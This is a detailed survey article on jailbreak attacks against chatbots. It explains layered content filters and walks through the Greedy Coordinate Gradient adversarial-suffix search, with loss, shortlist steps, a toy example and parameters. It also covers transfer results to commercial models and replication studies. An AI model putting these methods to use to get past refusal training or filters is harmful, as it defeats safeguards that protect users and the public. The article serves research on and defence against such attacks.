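# Jailbreak attacks on deployed AI content filters, from the adversarial suffixes of Zou et al. (2023) to 2026

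## What a jailbreak has to get past

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI system to produce content its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as working malware or instructions for a weapon. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to mobile phones, where it meant getting round restrictions set by the manufacturer, especially Apple. The best-known research on jailbreaking chatbots is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which showed that a computer could find jailbreaks automatically. Its program searched for an adversarial suffix, a string of text that makes a model far more likely to answer a forbidden request when a user adds it to the end.

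A jailbreak may have to get past two safeguards. The first is refusal training, in which developers train the model itself to decline certain requests. Many developers also run a content filter, a separate check outside the model that blocks a request or an answer. The two safeguards work on different text and fail in different ways, but discussions of jailbreaks often treat them as one. Even Zou and colleagues liken one of their tests to an exercise in bypassing "safety filters", although the test mostly measured the model's trained tendency to refuse.

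### Tokens and refusals

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ, it computes a probability p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it.

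A chatbot's software adds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) to the sequence before the user's message, and a marker after the message to show where the assistant's answer begins. The user controls only the message.

Refusal training changes the probabilities a model assigns to its next words. Without it, a model might well respond to a plain request for malware by starting to write the malware. After training, the first word might be "Sorry" with probability 0.98 and "Sure" with probability 0.01 (invented figures). The refusal is predicted text like any other, and its probability depends on every token in the sequence. Adding words can therefore change whether the model refuses, even if the meaning of the request stays the same, and a jailbreaker looks for words that have this effect.

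### One request through a deployed chatbot

When a user asks a commercial chatbot for a program that steals saved passwords, an input filter checks the message before it reaches the model. The filter is usually a classifier, a model trained to sort text into allowed and blocked. Microsoft runs classifiers on its Azure cloud service that rate each prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at one of four severity levels. A prompt over the limit returns an error message instead of an answer. Some systems reroute flagged requests instead of blocking them. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, hands them to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

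An input filter checks the whole request without seeing the model's answer. If the harmful meaning is clear only after the model decodes the message or pieces it together, a filter less capable than the model may miss it.

A message that passes the filter reaches the model, which is itself trained to refuse some requests. The model has the entire conversation and can interpret it better than a small classifier can. But it is also meant to be helpful, and many jailbreaks exploit that. What the model refuses can vary by account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for a model with advanced hacking skills, describes training the model to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk.

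If the model complies, an output filter checks its answer. Chat services display text as the model produces it, so the filter has to assess unfinished answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes such a filter, built by Anthropic. At every token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the service cuts the answer off when the estimate exceeds a set limit. In one round of testing, an apparent jailbreak resulted from a programming error in the surrounding software, which let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

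An output filter checks only the model's answer, so how the attacker got the model to comply makes no difference. A suffix of near-gibberish may overcome refusal training, but a password stealer can still be plainly visible in the answer. However, if the request set up a private vocabulary, the answer can look innocent without that context. Sharma and colleagues tried to address this by training the input filter to block attempts at coded communication.

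Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers still got past that pair of filters. They responded with a single filter that reads the answer together with the request. They also trained probes, which are classifiers that need very little compute and work on the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each token. Unlike a text filter, a probe has access to traces of how the model itself interpreted a disguised request.

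Monitoring happens after the model has answered. OpenAI lists "offline detection and threat disruption" beside refusals and classifiers, and Anthropic analyses patterns of misuse retroactively. Monitoring can cover weeks of conversations from one account, so it may catch somebody who spreads a forbidden task over many harmless-looking questions. It cannot withdraw an answer the user has already read, but the provider can use it to close the account or improve the filters.

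No developer expects any of these layers to stop every attack on its own, so developers stack them, an approach known in security as defence in depth. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice does no harm as long as the next slice is solid at that spot.

### The condition for success

Against such a system a jailbreak succeeds only if the request passes the input filter, the model complies, and the answer passes the output filter. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write this as a formula, here slightly simplified:

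Filter(P) = 0, Filter(LLM(P)) = 0, Judge(G, LLM(P)) = 1

P is the prompt, LLM(P) is the model's answer and G is the attacker's goal. The filter returns 1 for text it flags and 0 for text it lets through, and the judge returns 1 if the answer serves the goal. The judge is needed because a disguise that gets past every filter can also make the answer wrong, and a wrong answer is of little use to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues put hard science questions to Claude Opus 4 through two disguises that had got past filters, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other.

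Suppose testers use 1,000 disguised requests to test each layer separately. The input filter lets 100 of them through. The model, with no filters around it, complies with 200. The output filter, given a harmful answer to each request, lets 100 answers through. If the layers failed independently, the chance of getting past all three would be 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, or two successes in 1,000.

That estimate is right only if the layers fail independently. Suppose instead that 80 of the 1,000 requests are disguised in a way that the model can decode but the input filter cannot, and that the model replies in a form that the output filter cannot decode either. Suppose also that no other request gets past more than one layer. Each layer, tested separately, would have the same failure rate as before, but 80 requests in 1,000 would now succeed, forty times the estimate. The correct calculation multiplies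 conditional probabilities: 0.1 for passing the input filter, 0.8 for compliance among the requests that passed, and 1.0 for passing the output filter among those that the model answered.

Real filters show some of this dependence. In one test, Xin and colleagues attacked the open model Mistral-7B by having a second model keep rewriting the request. OpenAI's moderation filter missed 27% of the prompts and 22% of the answers. If those misses were independent, about 6% would have escaped at both stages, but 18% did. A shared disguise is one possible reason. Another is that mildly worded requests tend to get mildly worded answers, and both are hard to flag.

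Repetition also helps the attacker. If two in 1,000 attempts succeed, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. But 500 attempts from one account, most of them blocked, are conspicuous, so monitoring can catch an attacker whom the filters would eventually let through.

### Thresholds and false positives

A classifier typically produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, the score at which blocking starts. OpenAI's Moderation API, for instance, returns a value between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. According to Microsoft's *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, this value should not be read as a probability. A lower threshold reduces false negatives, the harmful requests and answers that the filter misses, but increases false positives, the harmless ones that it blocks.

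Because nearly all traffic is harmless, even a low false-positive rate blocks many harmless requests. If 100 in a million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest will block about 1,000 harmless requests, so more than nine in ten of its blocks are mistakes. If lowering the threshold lets the filter catch 99 but raises the false-positive rate to 1%, it stops four more harmful requests and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones.

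Operators often start by deciding how often a filter may refuse ordinary users. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the filters they compared to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges, and then measured how well each filter resisted attack. A claim about robustness means little without a refusal rate, because a filter that blocks everything is never bypassed. PromptGuard, a product tested by Xin and colleagues, came close to blocking everything. On a set of undisguised requests, it flagged every request, harmful or harmless. On the same set, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, caught 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation filter caught 77% and wrongly flagged 5%. The harmless requests were deliberately close in topic to the harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer wrongful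 flags.

Anthropic deliberately places the line well inside harmless territory and calls the gap between it and the doubtful cases a "safety margin". Fable 5 launched with a very wide margin in biology, where the filters blocked almost every question. In August 2026 the company redrew the boundary, which cut diversions to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Moving the threshold alone would have reduced protection for the sake of convenience. Anthropic also rewrote the rules behind the classifier and retrained it, and a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless text can miss less of the former while blocking less of the latter. Because of the margin, a bypass may reach only a harmless request, so a report that somebody "got past the filter" is hard to interpret without more detail.

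### What the attacker knows, and what "universal" means

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal numbers and can calculate how replacing a token would change the probability of a given answer. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at the results. Zou and colleagues used white-box attacks to compute suffixes on open models, whose internals anyone can download, and then tried those suffixes on commercial chatbots as black-box attacks. An attack transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was developed on.

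The filters around a commercial chatbot are normally black boxes too, though they reveal some information. On Microsoft's service, a blocked prompt produces an error, a blocked answer carries a label showing that the filter stopped it, and a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text. Software developers need these signals to handle each case, but an attacker can also use them to decide which layer to work on next.

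"Universal" has two meanings in this field. Zou and colleagues call an attack universal if one suffix works on many different requests, and they counted a success whenever the model made a reasonable attempt to comply. For Sharma and colleagues, a universal jailbreak is a technique, possibly automated, that reliably gets detailed and specific answers to the vast majority of questions in one area of harm, such as chemical weapons. They reason that a technique that works only now and then on single questions is of little use to a non-expert, who cannot check the answers and needs help with many separate steps. A suffix that is universal in the first sense can fall well short of this later standard.

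### Prompt injection and missing filters

Prompt injection is often confused with jailbreaking, but it is a different attack. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the victim is usually the person using the model. Microsoft lists the two separately, as "user prompt attacks" and "indirect attacks", and its detector for indirect attacks works only if the application marks where documents begin and end. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports resistance to jailbreaks and to prompt injections separately. An attacker may inject an instruction to do something that no harmful-content filter is designed to detect, such as forwarding a file, so a good record against one attack is weak evidence about the other.

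Sometimes there is no filter to bypass. Microsoft lets approved customers turn its filters off, or keep the ratings without the blocking. If the filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the data returned to the application includes a notice of this. An offensive answer produced under any of these conditions is a failure of the operator's setup and doesn't show how easily the filter can be fooled.

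### The layer that the 2023 suffixes defeated

The experiments of Zou and colleagues mainly defeated refusal training. Their search raised the probability that the model would begin its answer by agreeing to the request, and it did not account for a separate filter. The open models they ran it on had no such filter. The only filter they suspected was on Claude's chat page, where some requests produced no answer from the model at all. Claude's API seemed not to have one.

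Zou et al. expected filters to fall as well, because in image recognition, detectors meant to catch manipulated pictures had "universally failed". They judged that an attacker could beat the detector and the model together as easily as the model alone. Their direct evidence was thin. A word game, worked out by hand, seemed to get one request past the check on Claude's page. The analogy with image recognition is strongest when the attacker can run calculations on the filter as well as on the model. An attacker facing a hidden filter learns only whether each attempt got through, and the suffix results alone don't show how hard it is to find text that gets past both the filter and the model under those conditions.

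## How Zou et al. computed adversarial suffixes

Zou and colleagues named their search program Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). This white-box attack starts with a suffix of filler tokens and improves it by replacing one token at a time.

A month before the GCG paper came out, it was unclear whether any such program could beat refusal training. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used two existing search methods to try to make Vicuna, an open chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA model, produce toxic phrases. The better method succeeded in at most 8% of cases. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the search was weak, they tested both methods on GPT-2, an older and smaller model, using only test cases they had already solved by brute force. The better method solved 11% of them, or 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens, so its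 failure on Vicuna was poor evidence of safety. When they attacked models that accept both images and text through the images, they succeeded every time. They conjectured that a stronger search would do the same with text alone, and the GCG paper, which Carlini and Nasr co-wrote, confirmed this.

### The target

A search program needs an exact definition of success, so Zou and colleagues had theirs look for a suffix that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request and repeating it. If the request is "Tell me how to pick a lock", the target is "Sure, here is how to pick a lock". The target does not specify the rest of the answer.

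Zou et al. used a target that begins with "Sure" and repeats the request, which keeps the answer on the subject. If the target were only "Sure", a suffix could obtain it by changing the subject. For example, if the suffix amounts to "Never mind, tell me a joke", the model will agree and then tell a joke. A complete harmful answer would have been too specific a target, because a request usually has many possible answers and the model may be far more likely to give one of the others. A complete answer also fits only one request, and Zou et al. wanted a suffix that would work on many.

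Carlini and colleagues had noticed that once a model begins an answer with something harmful, it tends to carry on without further help. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared open models before and after refusal training and found that the training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, with much less effect on later tokens.

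Their experiments show that the first few tokens of an answer strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. The version of Llama-2-7B without refusal training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of forbidden requests. When they started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. They also gave models with refusal training the first few tokens of a harmful answer. As they supplied more tokens, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

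Qi and colleagues think the training examples are the cause. People who write example answers for training either comply or refuse from the start. They don't write answers that begin harmfully and then break off, so the model isn't trained to stop partway. *ShallowDefend*, an October 2026 paper on defences, still describes refusal training in current models as shallow in this sense.

### The loss

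GCG scores each suffix with a loss, a number that falls as the target becomes more likely:

L(x₁, …, xₙ) = −log p(y₁, …, yₘ | x₁, …, xₙ)

The tokens x₁, …, xₙ are the whole input: the system prompt, the request, the suffix and the marker that opens the assistant's answer. The tokens y₁, …, yₘ are the target opening, and p is the probability that the model will begin its answer with exactly those tokens, given that input. The loss uses the natural logarithm. A loss of 0 would mean that the target is certain, and the loss has no upper limit. GCG can change only the suffix tokens, each of which can be any token in the vocabulary, and it tries to find the combination with the lowest loss.

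The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the product of the token probabilities, so it is a sum with one term per token. Suppose the target has three tokens, with probabilities 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.004, and the loss is 4.61 + 0.69 + 0.22 = 5.52. Most of the loss comes from the first token, where refusal training has its greatest effect.

Real searches show the same imbalance. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's chatbot version of Llama-2. After 100 steps of ordinary GCG, the loss on the first target token was still above 10, which corresponds to a probability below one in 22,000. Searching for only the first token brought that loss close to zero in 100 steps. But the resulting suffixes rarely produced harmful answers until the program went on to search for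 the rest of the opening, so the longer target seems necessary.

The loss also takes little compute to calculate. The target is fixed in advance, so a single run of the model over the input and the target gives every probability in the sum, with no need to generate an answer and check it.

### Why text is hard to search

The idea of searching for inputs that make a model fail comes from image recognition, where researchers had spent a decade studying adversarial examples. These are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. To find one, an attacker computes the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each pixel would change the loss, which measures the classifier's error. The attacker then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that makes a mistake more likely, and repeats.

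An attacker can't adjust a token slightly, because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "lamp". Trying every combination is also infeasible, since Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token suffixes. Even testing every way to change just one of the 20 tokens would take 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 runs of the model.

One way around this is to work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, because they can be changed slightly. Zou and colleagues found it fairly easy to attack a model by adjusting embeddings directly, but the adjusted embeddings usually match no real token, and public chatbots accept only text. Two earlier methods, PEZ and GBDA, search using continuous values and then convert the result into tokens, but neither did well in Zou and colleagues' tests.

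In *HotFlip* (2017), Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues had found a way to use gradients while keeping to real text. They changed single characters to fool a classifier that sorted news articles by topic. In an article about the hundredth birthday of the South African township of Soweto, they changed "mood" to "mooP". The classifier had labeled the original article world news, but it labeled the altered one science and technology with 95% confidence.

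GCG represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, which is 1 for the token in use and 0 for all the others. A model normally looks up a token's embedding in a table, but a lookup has no gradient. Multiplying the one-hot vector by the table gives the same embedding through an operation that does have one. *ADAPT* (2026) makes this point when describing a harmless use of GCG, finding text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model.

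The program can therefore compute a slope g for every entry of the vector. If the token now in place is a, the estimated effect of replacing it with b is

change in loss ≈ g_b − g_a

One forward and one backward pass through the model give these slopes for every token at every position, so the program can estimate the effect of all 640,000 swaps at once.

The estimates can be badly wrong because a slope describes what happens close to the current token, while a swap jumps to another one. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that each slope g depends on both the direction and the distance to the new token's embedding, so a distant token can rank near the top even if it lies in a rather poor direction.

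### One step of the search

GCG uses the estimates only to draw up a shortlist and then tests candidates from it properly. Each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at every suffix position.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative slopes, which are the ones that should lower the loss most.
3. Make B copies of the current suffix. In each copy, pick one position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
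4. Run the model on all B copies and compute the exact loss of each.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and start again from there.

The search is called "greedy" because it takes the best swap at each step without planning ahead, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time. The published version moves to the best of the new copies even when its loss is higher than that of the current suffix. When making suffixes to use against other models, Zou and colleagues took the one with the lowest loss from the whole run.

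GCG chooses each token substitution by its exact loss, so the gradient doesn't have to be accurate. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged.

Almost all of this procedure already existed. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) also used the gradient to shortlist candidate tokens and then tested the shortlist exactly, but they were looking for prompts that would reveal what language models know, not for jailbreaks. With one of these prompts, a string of seemingly unrelated words, the model RoBERTa classified film reviews as positive or negative with 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for a prompt they had written by hand.

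GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in which positions it tests at each step. AutoPrompt picks one position before each step and tests replacements only there, so the step achieves little if that position has no good replacement. GCG spreads the same number of tests over all the positions and takes the best result. Zou and colleagues call this a "seemingly minor change" and report that it had a surprisingly large effect.

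Zou et al. also suggest why nobody had built a reliable attack of this kind before. Earlier work on text mostly tried to fool classifiers, where the attacker has to preserve the meaning because changing "good" to "bad" in a film review ought to change the verdict. When Ebrahimi and colleagues swapped whole words under rules that protected the meaning, they could fool a classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had judged correctly. A jailbreaker has more freedom because the suffix can be nonsense as long as the request before it is intact, though nonsense is also easier for a filter to spot.

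### A toy example

Suppose that a user writes "Name a colour" and the target is the one-word answer "Teal". The suffix has two positions and the vocabulary has four words. Each word's embedding is a single number: "the" is 0, "sea" is 1, "green" is 2 and "duck" is 3. Let u be the number of the first word and v the number of the second, and let the loss be

L = 0.2 + (u − 1)² + 0.3(v − 2)²

The search starts from "the the", where u and v are both 0. The loss is 2.4, so "Teal" has a probability of 0.09.

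At this point the slope is −2 in the first position and −1.2 in the second. The estimated change for a word is the slope times the word's number. For "duck" in the first position it is −2 × 3 = −6, so the estimated loss is 2.4 − 6 = −3.6. No suffix can have such a loss, as it would give "Teal" a probability above 1. Here are all six possible swaps, with the one that the gradient favours most at the top:

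| New suffix | Estimated loss | Exact loss | Probability of "Teal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| duck the | −3.6 | 5.4 | 0.005 |
| green the | −1.6 | 2.4 | 0.09 |
| the duck | −1.2 | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| the green | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| sea the | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| the sea | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.22 |

With k = 2, the shortlist at each position is "duck" and "green". That makes four candidates, few enough for GCG to test them all. It computes their exact losses and keeps "the green", which had ranked last by gradient. A program that chose by gradient alone would have picked "duck the" and cut the probability of "Teal" from 9% to 0.5%. If AutoPrompt had happened to pick the first position, it would have tested "duck the" and "green the" and found no improvement.

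The best suffix is "sea green", with a loss of 0.2 and a probability of 0.82. It is one swap away from "the green", but the gradient still ranks "sea" third in the first position, behind "duck" and "green". The next step therefore skips "sea" with k = 2 but tests it with k = 3, which finishes the search. The shortlist has to be long enough to include good tokens that the gradient ranks too low.

### The size of a real search

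In the main experiments, Zou and colleagues used 20 suffix positions, k = 256, B = 512 and 500 steps. The shortlists contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps at each step, and the program tests a random tenth of them. Over the whole run, it evaluates 500 × 512 = 256,000 candidates, fewer than the 640,000 needed to test every possible swap in a single step.

Later users of GCG have run searches of very different lengths. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which uses the algorithm to reconstruct a hidden input from a model's output, allows about 490,000 evaluations. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, makes its suffixes with 200 steps of 32 candidates each, or 6,400 evaluations, which is one-fortieth of the 2023 figure. A model that withstands a suffix from such a short search might still be vulnerable to one from a longer search.

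### One suffix for many requests

A suffix made this way fits one request on one model. To make a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues add up the losses from several requests, each with its own target opening, and look for a single suffix that lowers the total. They also limit the size of each request's gradient, so that no single request dominates, and add up the gradients to draw up the shortlists. Each added request increases the computation, because the program has to run every candidate suffix on every request.

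The program starts with one request, adds a second when the suffix works on the first, adds a third when the suffix works on both, and continues up to 25. This gave better results than searching on the full set from the start.

Several models can be combined in the same way, by adding their losses. The models must divide text into the same tokens, or the entries in their gradients won't line up. Zou and colleagues made the suffixes they tried on commercial chatbots using two sizes of Vicuna and, in one run, also two sizes of Guanaco, a related model.

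A suffix can be fairly universal even if it wasn't designed to be. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, made 1,200 suffixes for Google's small open model Gemma2-2B, each from a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful instructions. Most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

They also found that adding a GCG suffix made a harmful answer more likely even when they had already started the model's answer with the affirmative words. They traced this effect to the few marker tokens between the user's message and the answer. In a successful attack, the suffix has an unusually strong influence on what the model computes at those tokens, and the harmful request has very little. The more universal a suffix was, the stronger its influence there. When they blocked the flow of information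 from the suffix to the markers, nearly all the attacks failed, and many failed even with the affirmative opening already in place. So although GCG searches only for suffixes that produce an affirmative opening, the ones it finds also seem to weaken the request's influence on the model's answer.

### AdvBench

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, AdvBench, to measure the attack's success. It has two parts. The first is a list of 500 harmful strings, such as threats and false claims, averaging 16 tokens. The attack succeeds only if the model outputs the exact string, which tests how precisely an attacker can control the model. For this test, the program writes the entire user message instead of adding a suffix to a request.

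The second part is a list of 500 harmful behaviours, phrased as instructions. An attack succeeds if the model makes any reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction, which is much closer to what a jailbreaker wants. A person may have to judge whether an attempt is reasonable.

Zou and colleagues wrote 100 of the strings and 50 of the behaviours by hand and had a language model without refusal training produce more in the same style. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that over 45% of the 520 published behaviours were nearly identical to another entry. By a looser measure of similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI, so they have an interest in finding fault with free datasets. But a practitioner interviewed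 for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) also complained that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially.

### Results on open models

Zou and colleagues ran GCG and the earlier methods on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, with the same number of steps for each. For the tests on single strings and single behaviours, they used the first 100 entries of each list. For the universal test, they made one suffix from 25 behaviours and then tried it on 100 others that had played no part in the search. The attack success rates were:

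| Test | Vicuna, GCG | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Llama-2, GCG | Llama-2, AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | 88% | 25% | 57% | 3% |
| A separate suffix for each behaviour | 99% | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| One suffix, on the 25 behaviours used to make it | 100% | 96% | 88% | 36% |
| The same suffix, on 100 new behaviours | 98% | 98% | 84% | 35% |

PEZ and GBDA never produced an exact string and did no better than 11% on any test.

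The exact-string results are the clearest evidence that GCG is the better search method, because checking whether the model output the string takes no judgment. On harmful behaviours, AutoPrompt did about as well as GCG against Vicuna but worse against Llama-2, which was harder to attack. The comparison leaves out ARCA, the stronger of the two methods that Carlini and colleagues had tried a month earlier, so it doesn't show how much GCG improved on the best previous attack.

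The figures of 98% and 84% on new behaviours are the main evidence that a suffix can be universal. The repetition in AdvBench weakens this evidence somewhat. If nearly half the behaviours have a close copy elsewhere in the list, some of the 100 "new" ones probably resembled the 25 used to make the suffix. A more varied test might have given lower figures, but it would probably not have eliminated the effect, since Ben-Tov and colleagues found some universality even in suffixes made from a single request.

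On Llama-2, suffixes made separately for each behaviour worked 56% of the time, but one suffix made from 25 behaviours worked on 84% of new ones. This looks odd because a search that focuses on a single request ought to do at least as well. Since suffixes that work on most requests evidently exist, many of the separate searches must have missed one that would have worked. Carlini and colleagues had already concluded from their puzzles that a search can fail because it is weak, and not only because the model is robust.

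The same doubt applies to later, less impressive results for GCG. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran it on three newer open models. GCG succeeded on 93.3% of AdvBench behaviours with Qwen2.5-0.5B and 68.7% with Llama-3.2-1B when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The rates fell to 62.6% and 39.9% when they had GPT-4o judge whether the answers were actually harmful. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, by far the largest of the three, the rate was 4%.

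Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack in this way. They may be right, but the three models come from different developers and differ in much more than size. The searches also ran for only 200 steps of 100 candidates, or 20,000 evaluations, compared with 256,000 in 2023. GPT-OSS-20B may be much more robust than the 2023 models, or it may just need a longer search.

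## Transfer from open models to commercial chatbots

Because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their commercial models secret, Zou and colleagues had to develop their attacks on open models and transfer them. Researchers in image recognition already knew that a picture altered to fool one classifier often fools others. There was less evidence for text. An earlier study cited by Zou and colleagues searched for three-token prompts that made GPT-2 produce toxic text, and about half of the set also worked on a later OpenAI model.

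### The 2023 experiment

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes, using 25 harmful requests for each. They made two in separate runs on Vicuna alone and the third in a run on Vicuna and Guanaco together. They then added the suffixes to 388 other requests and sent these to five commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM-2, and two Anthropic models that they call Claude-1 and Claude-2.

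For comparison, they sent the same requests with nothing added, and with a plain instruction to start the answer with "Sure, here's", a trick that people already used by hand. The attack success rates were:

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
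| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these four suffixes ("ensemble") | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The paper became famous for its ensemble figures, which count a request as a success if at least one of the four suffixes worked. This is a reasonable measure of the danger, because an attacker can easily try one suffix after another, but it is a weaker measure of how well a given suffix transfers. None of the three original suffixes worked on more than 47.4% of the requests to any commercial model.

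PaLM-2's 66% success rate comes from an even more generous count. The other models ran at settings meant to give the same answer every time, but PaLM-2 ran at its default setting, which makes word choice partly random. Zou and colleagues checked eight of its answers to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. With four suffixes, that allowed up to 32 answers per request. If each of the 32 answers had an independent 3.3% chance of being harmful, about 66% of requests would count as successes.

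The paper's text gives slightly different success rates for OpenAI's models than its results table, which breaks the total down by method. One passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and another gives "up to 84%" for the two together. The discrepancy hardly matters for GPT-3.5, but for GPT-4 the table shows the attack working on less than half of the requests.

No suffix was best against every model. Including Guanaco in the search raised the success rate on Claude-1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4. Joining the three suffixes greatly raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on PaLM-2. GPT-4 often failed to interpret the long combined string and replied with a request for clarification. On Claude-2, even the ensemble succeeded on only 8 of the 388 requests.

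One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer among 13 open models. They computed three suffixes on each combination of Vicuna and Guanaco that Zou et al. (2023) had used, but measured success more strictly. They used a smaller, more varied selection of AdvBench requests. They had Llama Guard, Meta's open content classifier, judge the answers, because the earlier measure had counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. They also subtracted from each model's success rate the share of requests it answered harmfully without a suffix.

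Transfer was inconsistent. Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average gain was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Google's Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat.

Developers had trained all the resistant models with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. Vicuna and most of the other vulnerable models had learned to refuse solely by imitating example answers. Meade and colleagues conclude that imitation can teach a model to refuse ordinary harmful requests without making it robust to attack.

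That division can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had also used preference optimisation on GPT-3.5, and Meade and colleagues still reproduced the transfer to that model using the older measure of success. They saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put limited weight on both results, since OpenAI might have blocked such suffixes by then or might run filters that outsiders can't see. When they copied the original test on four open models, they came close to the original success rates. Their results are consistent with the 2023 figures but show that those figures don't extend to chatbots in general.

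Some of the failures may come from weak suffixes. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours at most. The three suffixes they computed directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points, and two of them obtained no harmful answers. A suffix that fails on the model it was made for is a poor test of transfer. When Meade and colleagues repeated the 2023 test of universal suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat, results varied widely among the three suffixes, so a result from one suffix, like the 84% in the original paper, depends partly on luck.

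Suffixes made from many requests seem to transfer better than those made from one. *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* (2024) took suffixes computed on Vicuna and tried them on Mistral, another open model. Suffixes made for single requests succeeded 51% of the time, while one suffix made from many requests succeeded 88% of the time. The paper then adapted the suffixes to Mistral with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries changes and keeps those that earn a better score. This raised the success rates by only 4 or 5 percentage points. These figures count any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so they probably overstate the number of harmful answers.

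### Why suffixes transfer

The attacks may transfer better to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers trained it on answers from ChatGPT, making it partly a copy of GPT-3.5. In image recognition, attacks transfer much better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. Zou and colleagues therefore warn that the lower success rates on GPT-4 and Claude-2 don't prove that newer models are more robust, since Vicuna may resemble those models less.

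They suggest testing this explanation with similar copies of other commercial models. They also report that suffixes computed on LLaMA models trained on Claude's answers had a higher average success rate against a group of commercial models than suffixes from other sources. The average doesn't show whether those suffixes worked especially well on Claude, as the explanation predicts they would.

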